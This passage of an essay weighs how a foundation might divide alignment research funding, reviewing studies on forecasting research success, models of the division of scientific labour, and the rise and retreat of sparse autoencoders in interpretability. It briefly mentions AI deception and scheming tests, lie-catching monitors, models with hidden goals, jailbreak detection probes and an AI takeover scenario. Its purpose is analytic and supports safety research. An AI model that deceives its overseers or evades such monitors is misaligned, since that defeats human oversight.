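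These studies only weakly support Shaw's five-year limit. Fang and colleagues counted the publications from each grant's first five years, and the scores predicted even those poorly. A short horizon doesn't seem to be enough for accurate predictions, at least when all the proposals are already fairly good. The foundation's ten approaches are probably all fairly good, since each has already persuaded somebody to fund it.

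### Rating ideas before and after the work

Citations are a rough measure of success, and medicine is very different from alignment research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) offers a closer comparison. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas for research on language models, some from human researchers and some from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to each carry out one of these ideas, assigned at random. The researchers spent about 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers, which another 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

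| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before the work, the AI ideas looked clearly better than the human ones. Afterwards they scored lower, although with only 43 ideas this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that is much less likely to be due to chance.

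More important for the foundation's board, Si and colleagues found that the ideas' scores at the start were, in most cases, only weakly correlated with their scores at the end. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first scores predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement among the AI ideas, it was −0.32, so the ideas that excited reviewers most at the start tended to get lower excitement scores at the end.

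The reviewers' comments help explain this. Before the work was done, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, the reviewers looked at the results and also noticed problems they had hardly mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with other methods and high computing costs. Some of these problems were visible in the original proposals. A board could therefore get better advice by asking its reviewers to estimate separately the chance that an approach will work and its value if it does, instead of giving one combined score.

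The correlations are limited evidence. They come from only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, so the true correlations could be moderately high or even negative. Different people reviewed the ideas and the papers, and ordinary disagreement between reviewers would weaken the correlation even if the quality of the ideas were predictable. The ideas were also all about new ways of prompting language models and were designed to take no more than three months. Still, it is striking that experts did so badly at judging small projects in their own field.

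### Can AI systems predict better?

Reviewers may find this difficult partly because a person can remember only a small part of what other researchers have tried. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a standard test. Given a description of the goal and of both ideas, a model had to predict which idea had scored better. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model was right 77.1% of the time after training on past pairs.

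So a model can learn patterns from past results that help predict new ones. But every idea in these pairs had already done well enough for someone to publish its score, and Mule and colleagues mostly left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to predict. Training the model also required thousands of past comparisons on agreed tests. Alignment has many benchmarks, but it has no record of which approaches succeed in controlling future systems, because those systems do not exist yet.

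Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five AI models the code for a machine-learning task, its current score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. For example, one proposal was to add a second model and average its predictions with those of the first, which cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of 269 cases. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49), but it underestimated the size of large changes.

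This is far better than the NIH panels did, though part of the gap comes from how the studies were designed. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would cover a wide range. It is easier to predict the results of such a mixture than to rank ideas that were all meant to help. Fang and colleagues looked only at good applications, which narrowed the range. We can't infer from either figure how well the same forecaster would do with a different set of proposals.

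The tasks in the AI study all had a clear goal and a quick result, so both Shaw and Fischer would expect good forecasts. Yet Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation on a task to recognise abusive comments and only 39% on a task to identify dog breeds. Something besides deadlines and clear goals must affect how predictable research is. A forecaster's good record on one kind of problem therefore gives a board only weak evidence of how well they will forecast another kind.

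### What AI safety experts think is promising

Nobody seems to have done a before-and-after study of whole alignment approaches. The nearest thing is a survey by O'Brien and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in May 2025. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Only 53 took part, and they rated only the areas they knew about.

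Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or 10 billion dollars in damage. The second was that an extra 10 million dollars over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings *importance* and *tractability*, and multiplied them to get the area's *promise*.

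| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Checking and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 |
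| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |

The order at the top depends on very few people. Only three respondents rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its promise would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, so its lower score is probably more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the small sample limits confidence in the results, and that respondents may have favoured their own areas. They had invited many of the experts because of their important papers in the listed areas.

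Even a larger survey would measure only how strongly experts agree that 10 million dollars would bring measurable progress, not how much progress they expect, so the product is a poor substitute for an expected gain. The amount of money also matters. Experts rated access control, which limits who can use or tamper with a system, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think that areas like this need larger programmes over several years. A board that wants to move most of a field's money is planning such a programme, so a ranking for grants of 10 million dollars could mislead it.

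The survey measured opinions, and no one yet knows whether the areas with high scores will produce better research. O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area. In a few years, someone could use those indicators to check the ratings, and funders would learn more from that than from another round of ratings.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. Experts apparently have little trouble finding work worth doing. But the foundation already has ten approaches that somebody thinks are worth doing, and it needs to know which is best.

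### Criticism without a ranking

If experts can't rank good proposals reliably, they may still be able to say what is wrong with a bad one. DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, base their account of pursuit on this kind of criticism. They treat research as a practice of asking and answering questions that has its own norms, and they think people can criticise a project that breaks one. Some of these norms are obligations and prohibitions, which depend on what a question is like and who is able to answer it, so a critic does not need to compare every project with every other.

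For instance, the foundation could refuse to pay for an experiment if the researchers can't name any result that would count against their method. It could also criticise a group that has rare access to a company's models but never tests the safety methods the company relies on. A group without that access would have done nothing wrong by not testing them. Neither judgment requires the board to estimate the chance that an approach will succeed.

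This makes good use of what reviewers can do. Fang and colleagues report general agreement that panels can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, even though they are bad at ranking the sound ones. But all ten approaches might pass, which would leave the board with no reason to prefer one of them. As Fischer notes, norms that rule out only extreme cases leave most decisions open.

### Planning for several futures

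Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, accepts that it may be impossible to predict the future of science but thinks we can still describe several ways it might go. He borrows this method from futures research, where people write *scenarios* of possible futures, including unlikely ones, to prepare for them. He thinks something is worth pursuing only relative to a goal or to a future we want to bring about or be ready for.

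Virmajoki applies this to the criteria that philosophers have proposed. Šešelja and Straßer, for example, want scientists to develop alternatives that could replace an accepted theory in a crisis. That is good advice if there will be crises, but otherwise the work on replacements would be wasted. Virmajoki does not reject the advice, but he wants its supporters to say which futures it does and doesn't prepare us for.

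Although he is concerned with criteria, a board could also use scenarios to examine approaches. In one future, AI models continue to write out their reasoning in words people can follow, while in another they do most of it in a form nobody can read. Monitoring written reasoning could be very valuable in the first future and nearly useless in the second, where interpretability would matter more. The board might discover that seven of its ten approaches depend on the first future, which it would not have learned by scoring each approach separately.

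Anyone can describe a future in which their own approach turns out to be essential. Virmajoki leaves aside how likely each scenario is and argues that an improbable one may still be important enough to prepare for. This is true of an AI takeover, for example. Scenarios can help a board notice what it has overlooked, but a board with a limited budget can't prepare for everything, so it still has to forecast which futures are more likely.

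### How much weight can a ranking bear?

Bansal and colleagues roughly estimate how much is gained by choosing ideas on their predicted value. They assume that the ideas' true and predicted values both follow a bell curve. On average, the idea with the highest predicted value then has a fraction of the best idea's advantage over a typical idea, and that fraction equals the correlation between predictions and results. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, which is a correlation of 0.7, so choosing the idea it rated highest would secure about 70% of that advantage.

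The same calculation gives 17% for the expert ratings of how effective the AI ideas would be, 2% for the ratings of the human ideas, and about 9% for NIH scores among the better applications. These figures are very rough, partly because citations do not follow a bell curve and the studies by Si and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues covered small projects. Still, choosing between alignment approaches looks more like ranking good grant applications than forecasting the score of a short experiment, because the work takes years, there is no agreed measure of success, and the worst candidates have already dropped out.

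Suppose the best of the ten approaches would achieve 10 units more than a typical one if it received most of the money. With a correlation of 0.17, the board can expect its favourite to achieve only 1.7 units more than a typical one. That is a good reason to prefer the favourite when everything else is equal, as when the board has one small grant left to give, but a weak reason to close nine other groups, because the loss of their work could easily exceed 1.7 units.

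Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could just pick out the best fifth of applications and the funder could then draw lots among them. This may be sensible for thousands of separate grants, but few people would be comfortable drawing lots to decide which approach gets most of a field's researchers and computing power. If a ranking of good approaches is only slightly better than a lottery, they should be almost as uncomfortable giving most of those resources to the top-ranked approach.

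The board may learn more by paying for a little research than by paying for more opinions. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 for an average project, plus computing costs. For that price, reviewers could look at results instead of guessing. Funding such trials concedes part of Feyerabend's point, since the evidence comes from doing the research, but nobody has to finish the research first. Trials work best for approaches that can produce results on a small scale. If an approach needs most of the field's computing power before it produces any clear result, the board can't try it out this way and would have to rely on the kind of forecast that experts make badly.

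## If one approach is the most promising, should most researchers work on it?

The foundation's board could not decide how to divide its money from a ranking alone, even a perfect one. If it knew for certain that A was the most promising of the ten approaches, it might still do better to fund the next team to work on B, because the value of another team depends on how many teams an approach already has.

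### Worth pursuing for whom?

Šešelja and colleagues point out that an approach is worth pursuing only for somebody and for some purpose. In their formula, it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if doing so helps to achieve a set of goals Z. They call this *individual* pursuit-worthiness when Y is one scientist and *communal* pursuit-worthiness when Y is a scientific community. Individual pursuit-worthiness depends partly on the scientist's skills, career and ethical views, so a biologist who objects to experiments on live animals may have good reason to stay out of a project that would greatly benefit her field.

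Calling work "worth pursuing" can also express two different kinds of claim. A *research directive* tells a particular person or group what to work on. An *evaluative stance* is a judgement that the work would be in the field's interest, whoever does it. An interpretability researcher can, without contradiction, take the stance that debate deserves much more work while she carries on with interpretability.

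In 1977 Kuhn considered what would happen if all scientists chose theories by the same rules. He worried that under lenient rules they would rush to each attractive new theory before supporters of the old one could respond, and that under strict rules nobody would try a new theory. He concluded that science depends on reasonable people disagreeing. Šešelja and colleagues think he overlooked that several theories can pass the same test at once, so scientists can agree about which theories deserve work and then divide them up according to taste and training.

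So a field can have variety without disagreement, but we still don't know how much variety it should have. If all ten of the foundation's approaches pass the test, the board has to decide how many teams each gets. Its grants also work much like directives, since researchers without funding will mostly have to work on something else.

### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes an imaginary day in 1787. Until noon, given the evidence, the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston has a probability of 0.51, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry has a probability of 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two numbers. If every chemist works on the more probable theory, nobody develops Lavoisier's chemistry in the morning, and nobody defends phlogiston once news of the experiment has spread. Each chemist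 has behaved reasonably, but the whole field works on one theory because it is two percentage points more probable than the other.

Kitcher was grateful for stubborn scientists who ignore such odds. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston when only a handful of chemists still took it seriously. Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown it was impossible.

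Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit allows chemists to all accept one theory while pursuing different ones, but it doesn't explain why they should divide their work this way. Kitcher replied that a chemist who only wants to end up with true beliefs would seem to have no reason to pursue the less probable theory. Peirce's economy of research can give her one, because she can sometimes learn more by working on the less probable theory. But every other chemist has the same reason, so they might all end up working on that theory. She has to consider what her colleagues are doing to see why she should do something different.

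In Kitcher's model, N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays, which everyone considers the better method, or build models and guess. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, up to a ceiling that represents how good the method is. Kitcher assumed that chemists recognise a correct answer when they see one and, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods never both succeed. He then asked which division of the chemists between the methods gives the best chance that somebody finds the structure.

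Suppose the first few people on a method help the most and later ones help less. Kitcher represented this by giving n people a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. If p₁ and p₂ are the ceilings of the better and the worse method, the best number of people to put on the better one is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The chemists should split between the two methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. This is more likely to hold if there are many chemists (large N), if the methods respond quickly to added workers (large k), or if the methods are about equally good (p₁ close to p₂).

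### Ten teams

Suppose the board has narrowed its choice to A and B and has ten equally good teams. Exactly one of the approaches can succeed, and the board thinks there is a 60% chance it is A. Each team on the right approach has a 30% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, so n such teams all fail with probability 0.7^n. Putting n teams on A therefore gives a 0.6(1 − 0.7^n) chance that at least one succeeds, and putting n teams on B gives a 0.4(1 − 0.7^n) chance.

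| Teams on A | Teams on B | Chance through A | Chance through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The best split is six teams on A and four on B, which does very slightly better than an even split and far better than putting all ten on A. The tenth team on A would add less than 0.01 to the total, because if A can work at all, the other nine will almost certainly succeed, whereas the first team on B adds 0.12.

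Dividing the teams also protects the board if it has the probabilities backwards. If B is really the approach with a 60% chance, putting six teams on A and four on B still gives about an 81% overall chance of success, while putting all ten on A gives only 39%. This protection matters a good deal because experts seem to be bad at ranking good proposals.

The board would have to be about 96% sure of A before the tenth team on A was worth as much as the first on B. Anyone that confident has practically accepted A. So if each extra team adds less than the one before, the board member who didn't want to end the other groups' grants without evidence that A was right is close to correct.

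### When half a field is not enough

Now suppose that an approach has no chance with fewer than eight teams, but is sure to succeed with eight or more if it is the right one. Putting all ten teams on A gives a 0.6 chance of success, while putting five on each approach gives none. The board should therefore concentrate on A, even if it were only 51% sure that A is the right approach. In this case, the other board member is correct that grounds to pursue A are enough.

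Kitcher also considered a gentler critical mass, where the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. He found that if a method needs the whole workforce or more to reach its ceiling, everyone should use the better method. If it needs fewer people, dividing the workforce can still be best. For example, if eight teams reach the ceiling on Kitcher's curve, six teams on A and four on B give a chance of 0.71, against 0.6 for ten on A, because four teams on B achieve half of what eight would. Concentration is better in the harsher example only because of the strong assumption that seven teams achieve nothing.

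The two approaches may also need different numbers of teams. Suppose A benefits from each extra team as it did in the table, but B needs eight teams to have any chance. Ten teams on A still give a 0.58 chance of success, while eight on B and two on A give 0.71, so the board should send most of its teams to the approach it thinks *less* likely to be right.

The case for concentrating alignment research would be stronger if the research had large fixed costs. If researchers can test a method only by training a very large model with it, ten groups with a tenth of the computing power each may learn much less than one group with all of it. Some work on training methods may be like this. But several groups already work in parallel on interpretability and scalable oversight, and can get results without combining their resources.

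Shared tools can have a similar effect. Once someone builds good software for examining a model's internals, later teams can use it with little extra work, so the tenth team may achieve more than the first did. This is a reason to concentrate only if the tools are useless for other approaches. A collection of test models with hidden goals, for example, would help both people who examine a model's internals and people who monitor its behaviour.

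The effect of a deadline depends on how many teams each approach needs. In the first ten-team example, a board with time for only one attempt should divide its teams, since dividing them gives 0.83 and concentrating them gives 0.58. But if each approach needs eight teams, a deadline strengthens the case for concentration, because there is no time to try one approach after the other.

Kitcher described another way in which urgency can favour concentration. Two rival theories have probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true. If everybody works on the true one, the field gains u₁, and if everybody works on the false one, it loses u₁. If the field divides, there is a chance p that the true theory overcomes its problems and settles the question, which is worth a smaller amount, u₂. Dividing is better if

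p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, u₁ is 10, u₂ is 6 and p is 0.5. Dividing is then worth 3 and concentrating is worth 2. If the value of acting early raises u₁ to 20, concentrating is worth 4 and becomes the better choice. But Kitcher assumed that being wrong does exactly as much harm as being right does good. If the harm from everyone working on the wrong safety method were 25, concentrating would be worth only 2 again. The case for concentrating because time is short therefore also depends on how bad it would be to choose wrongly.

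### Would researchers divide themselves?

No single board assigns everyone in a field, but Kitcher thought that ambition might lead researchers to spread themselves across methods. If each researcher using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, someone on a crowded method may prefer a less promising one with fewer competitors. In the first ten-team example, teams that chose this way would settle at seven on A and three on B. Their chance of success would be 0.81, close to the best possible.

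Ambition doesn't help if an approach needs a critical mass, because a single team that leaves A for B will achieve nothing there. Kitcher suggested that powerful laboratory directors could solve this by moving many researchers at once.

Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule is the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens considered projects for which a second success adds little. If scientists earned credit for raising their own project's chances, too many would join the weaker project, since some of its successes would only duplicate the stronger one's. The priority rule makes the stronger project more attractive, and Strevens thought this brings the division of scientists between the projects close to optimal.

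*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens assumed scientists' findings would hold up when others repeated the work. They often don't, and the priority rule discourages scientists from checking each other's findings because they get little credit for coming second. This is a serious problem for alignment, where a false report of success could lead a company to rely on a method that doesn't work.

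Kitcher and Strevens also assumed that scientists know how many colleagues are working on each project, and how a project's chances depend on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, used simulations to test what happens without these assumptions. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface 35 units across, where distance represented how hard it was to communicate. Each scientist could see what others within a certain radius were doing, and joined whichever of two equally valuable projects she thought she would help more.

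When everyone could see everyone else, most scientists chose the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier one, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who saw few colleagues thought the easier project was short of people and that she could make a big difference there. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that real scientists don't usually know what everyone in their field is working on either, and doubt that scientists could correct the error by guessing how many colleagues they had missed.

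In other simulations, the scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how hard the projects were. Up to 12% of the 500 scientists then chose the wrong project, usually the easier one. With only 50 scientists, the error was about 17% even when they disagreed very little, with too many choosing the harder project.

Muldoon and Weisberg think such disagreement is normal. Chemists who believed in phlogiston had no chance of discovering the real principles of chemistry, so a figure like 0.6 can only describe how people would bet. Reasonable people may bet differently. The foundation has the same difficulty with its own probabilities. It can do more about the first problem, by finding out how many people work on each approach and publishing the numbers.

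Some alignment researchers are less concerned because they expect promising directions to attract people over time, and suspect that a direction that has persuaded nobody after many years is not very productive. Popularity is some evidence of promise, but *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) shows how it can mislead. In its model, scientists permanently specialise in one of two risky fields, and news about a field arrives faster when more people work in it. If the news consists of failures, everyone ends up in the same field. Each month without a failure makes the field look safer, so more people join, and the continued absence of failures then looks even more reassuring. The same could happen with a safety method that people trust because nobody has seen it fail yet.

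### Explorers and followers

Kitcher's chemists choose from a known list of methods, but alignment researchers may not have thought of the best approach yet. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon represented possible approaches as places on a map, with the most significant ones on hills that nobody could see in advance. Some simulated scientists ignored what others had done, *followers* preferred approaches that others had already tried, and *mavericks* avoided those approaches. Groups of followers did worse than groups that ignored others' work, and groups of mavericks did far better than either.

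If alignment worked like this, nobody should join A, however promising it looked. But the result depends on how Weisberg and Muldoon set up the simulation. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, by Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, identifies errors in their argument and shows that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* confirms that the original program worked as described, but shows that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can change the results a great deal.

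*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) presents a different model, in which a mixture of explorers and followers does better under most conditions. Explorers find fruitful areas, and followers then investigate them more thoroughly. This is the more plausible picture of alignment, since somebody has to repeat and extend a promising result before anyone can rely on it. The board should therefore put some money into ideas outside its ten approaches, though it can't work out how much from any of these models.

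### How long should variety last?

A field may need a variety of approaches only until it has learned enough to choose between them. Zollman (2007) simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between methods and share their results with some of their colleagues. In some conditions, the community reached the right answer more reliably, but more slowly, when its members knew less about each other's results.

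Knowing less about each other's early results can help research groups. Suppose an old monitor catches 50% of a model's lies and a new one catches 60%, but nobody knows this yet. A group tests the new monitor on five lies. It has a 32% chance of catching two or fewer and so looking worse than the old one. If every other group hears about that result and gives up on the new monitor, the field loses the better tool. If three groups each run the same test before comparing results, the chance that all three are disappointed is about 3%.

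In 2010 Zollman used the history of stomach ulcer research to illustrate the value of *transient diversity*, or temporary variety. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes his view that variety should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never settle on one. He suggested maintaining it by limiting the information scientists share or by having scientists start with extreme opinions. Combining the two methods made the variety last too long and did more harm than either alone.

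*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examines the claim that less communication helps. The example suggests one reason for caution about that claim. If the group had tested the new monitor on 100 lies instead of five, it would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing the monitor catch fewer than half, so withholding the result from anyone would have gained little. Withholding results about safety could also be dangerous. The board could get much of the benefit of withholding results by promising each group enough money to finish its tests, whatever other groups report.

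### Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn valued disagreement when scientists choose between theories, but he also gave the best-known argument for commitment. Scientists who share a paradigm can stop debating first principles and study a narrow range of problems in great detail. They build specialised equipment and persist when an experiment fails. They also know precisely what to expect, so they can notice when something goes wrong, and their commitment eventually helps expose the paradigm's faults.

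If this is right, researchers who share methods may achieve much more together than the same number working separately. But Kuhn was describing fields that already had a paradigm. He thought a paradigm earns its position by solving problems that people in the field already recognise as acute, and some alignment researchers conclude that results create paradigms. They think a researcher should find out which problems people with other approaches consider important and solve one of them with her own methods, rather than spend her time trying to persuade everyone. For example, if she used interpretability to catch a kind of deception that specialists in monitoring had missed, they would have a good reason to take up her methods.

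On this view, a board that concentrated its money to give alignment a paradigm would be seeking agreement on methods before there was evidence that they work. Paying everyone to use the same methods would not show that the methods solve anything.

Others in the field deny that researchers should converge on similar directions. They would like people to agree on a narrower question: whether a given approach would help align a very capable system if it succeeded. This is close to what Šešelja and colleagues call an evaluative stance. People who agreed on the answer could still disagree about which approach is the most promising, and work on different ones. Agreement on this question would also help the board more than agreement about methods would, because dividing ten teams between A and B is pointless if B would not help even if it worked.

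### Adjusting support step by step

The board can change the division over time. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, recommend "dynamic trajectories of support", in which funders adjust each project's share as the work goes on instead of deciding its worth only once.

Suppose the ten teams have two periods to work, and each team on the right approach has a 30% chance of success in each period. The board could put all ten on A and, if they fail, move nine of them to B. Or it could begin with six on A and four on B, and continue with five on each. Both plans give a 0.97 chance of success by the end, but the chance of success in the first period is 0.58 under the first plan and 0.83 under the second. If there is no deadline, the only disadvantage of concentrating first is that success is likely to come later.

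If each approach needs eight teams at once, trying them in turn is much better than dividing the teams between them. Putting all ten teams on A and then all ten on B is certain to succeed, while putting five on each achieves nothing in either period. But this works only if people can still switch to B after A has failed. Baccara and colleagues assume that researchers can never switch, and in practice the skills B requires may disappear while everyone is working on A. In the example, A needs only eight teams, so the board can assign the other two to B to preserve those skills.

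The best adjustments may be smaller than people expect. In the first example, if six teams on A and four on B all fail in the first period, the chance that A is the right approach falls from 60% to about 42%. B is then more likely to be right, but the best response is to move just one team from A to B.

Real projects do not come with such numbers, so Penn and Bauer suggest watching how a project responds to new experiments, to other models scientists are developing, and to changes in how people use its results. They compare, for example, Ptolemaic astronomy with modern pseudoscientific claims that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. They want philosophers of science who know the field to work alongside the researchers and make these judgements as the project develops.

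Someone who sees a project's staff every day may find it hard to recommend cutting its funding. Penn and Bauer want these philosophers to stay active among other philosophers, who can assess their work. The board could also decide before each period which results would lead it to move a team, so that the decision would depend less on loyalty to its members.

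## What does the rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders show?

In 2023 and 2024, much of the research on how language models work internally focused on one technique, the *sparse autoencoder*. In 2025, some of its leading users compared it with simpler methods, were disappointed by the results and cut back their work on it. Several of them published their reasons, so outsiders can trace how alignment researchers concentrated on a promising approach and then changed their minds.

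The technique belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers. These include the weights, which stay the same once training ends, and the activations, which depend on what the model is reading. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalls that researchers began with image models, where they could sometimes tell what a single neuron did. One neuron, for instance, responded to cars and drew on other neurons that responded to wheels underneath. Researchers at Anthropic, the AI company Amodei runs, turned to language models in 2021. They found a few neurons like this, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

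Their explanation was *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent dogs, music and taxes. It can represent dogs as (1, 0), music as (−0.5, 0.87) and taxes as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes when any of the three comes up, so it seems meaningless on its own. But the two numbers together still show which concept is present, as long as two concepts seldom come up at once.

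### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network meant to undo this mixing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each word or piece of a word in the input, Gemma's twelfth layer produces a list of 2,304 activations, *x*. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns *x* into a longer list of 73,728 numbers, called *latents*, and sets nearly all of them to zero. Typically between 80 and 320 latents stayed active, depending on the version.

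The second half, the decoder, has a direction *d* for each latent, which is itself a list of 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, *z*, and adds up the results. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves so that x̂ comes close to *x* with few active latents. The simplest version minimises the average of

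‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a penalty for using latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million words and word pieces, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, people or another AI model read the passages on which a latent is most active and try to describe what the passages have in common. Anthropic's researchers found one latent for hesitating or hedging and another for kinds of music that express discontent. They call such latents *features*, and they can also turn a feature up to see its effect. When they did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

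Researchers hoped that these features were the units the model computes with. If activations are sums of a few concept directions, the wrong directions should reconstruct them poorly, so a good reconstruction would suggest that the autoencoder had found the right ones. But this inference can fail. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, which is different from recovering the model's own structure.

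Success with sparse autoencoders would have brought a large benefit. Marks, who worked on one of Anthropic's experiments with the method, says many people saw it as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that needs an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. With such an account, someone could in principle check all of a model's concepts for signs of deception.

### How the effort gathered

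*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey 2025) describes several years in which researchers knew about the jumbled neurons but made little progress with them. A 2022 study of superposition in toy models then set off a search for a practical solution. Several groups, including Sharkey's, soon tried sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s. In 2023 two teams reported readable features in small language models. By 2024 researchers had scaled the method up to GPT-4 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, where Anthropic found more than 30 million features. Others had published large collections of autoencoders for open models.

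The method had many of the signs of promise that philosophers list. It addressed a recognised problem that had blocked the field, and it had a well-understood analogy in another science. It also had what Šešelja and Straßer call a programmatic character, because researchers could see how to work on its faults. For example, the penalty in the formula discourages large values, so early autoencoders understated how strongly features were active. Within about a year, researchers designed versions that reduced this problem.

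By Laudan's measure the rate of progress was high too, if a better reconstruction with the same number of latents counts as a solved problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this kind of work and now regrets measuring progress that way (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but the team did not know what a slightly smaller error meant, or how small the error had to be before the features became useful. The team feels that it learned little in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 results about whether autoencoders could make any activation readable.

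### The tests of 2025

Researchers can also study activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to judge, say, whether a prompt asks for help with a crime. Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to improve on this, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidents of the training data and so work better on unfamiliar text.

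Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had made the front page. For each task, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on a validation set, then checked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the results. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and adding these probes made average performance slightly worse.

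They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabeling up to half the examples at random. The autoencoders still brought no improvement on average. In eight tests on altered text, such as translations or questions about cartoon characters in place of historical figures, they often did worse than an ordinary probe.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the Google DeepMind team published similar results on a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise prompts from users who wanted to do harm, then tested the probes on new datasets and new *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

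They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on new ones. No single latent was an adequate classifier, even on the training prompts. Probes that used about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts.

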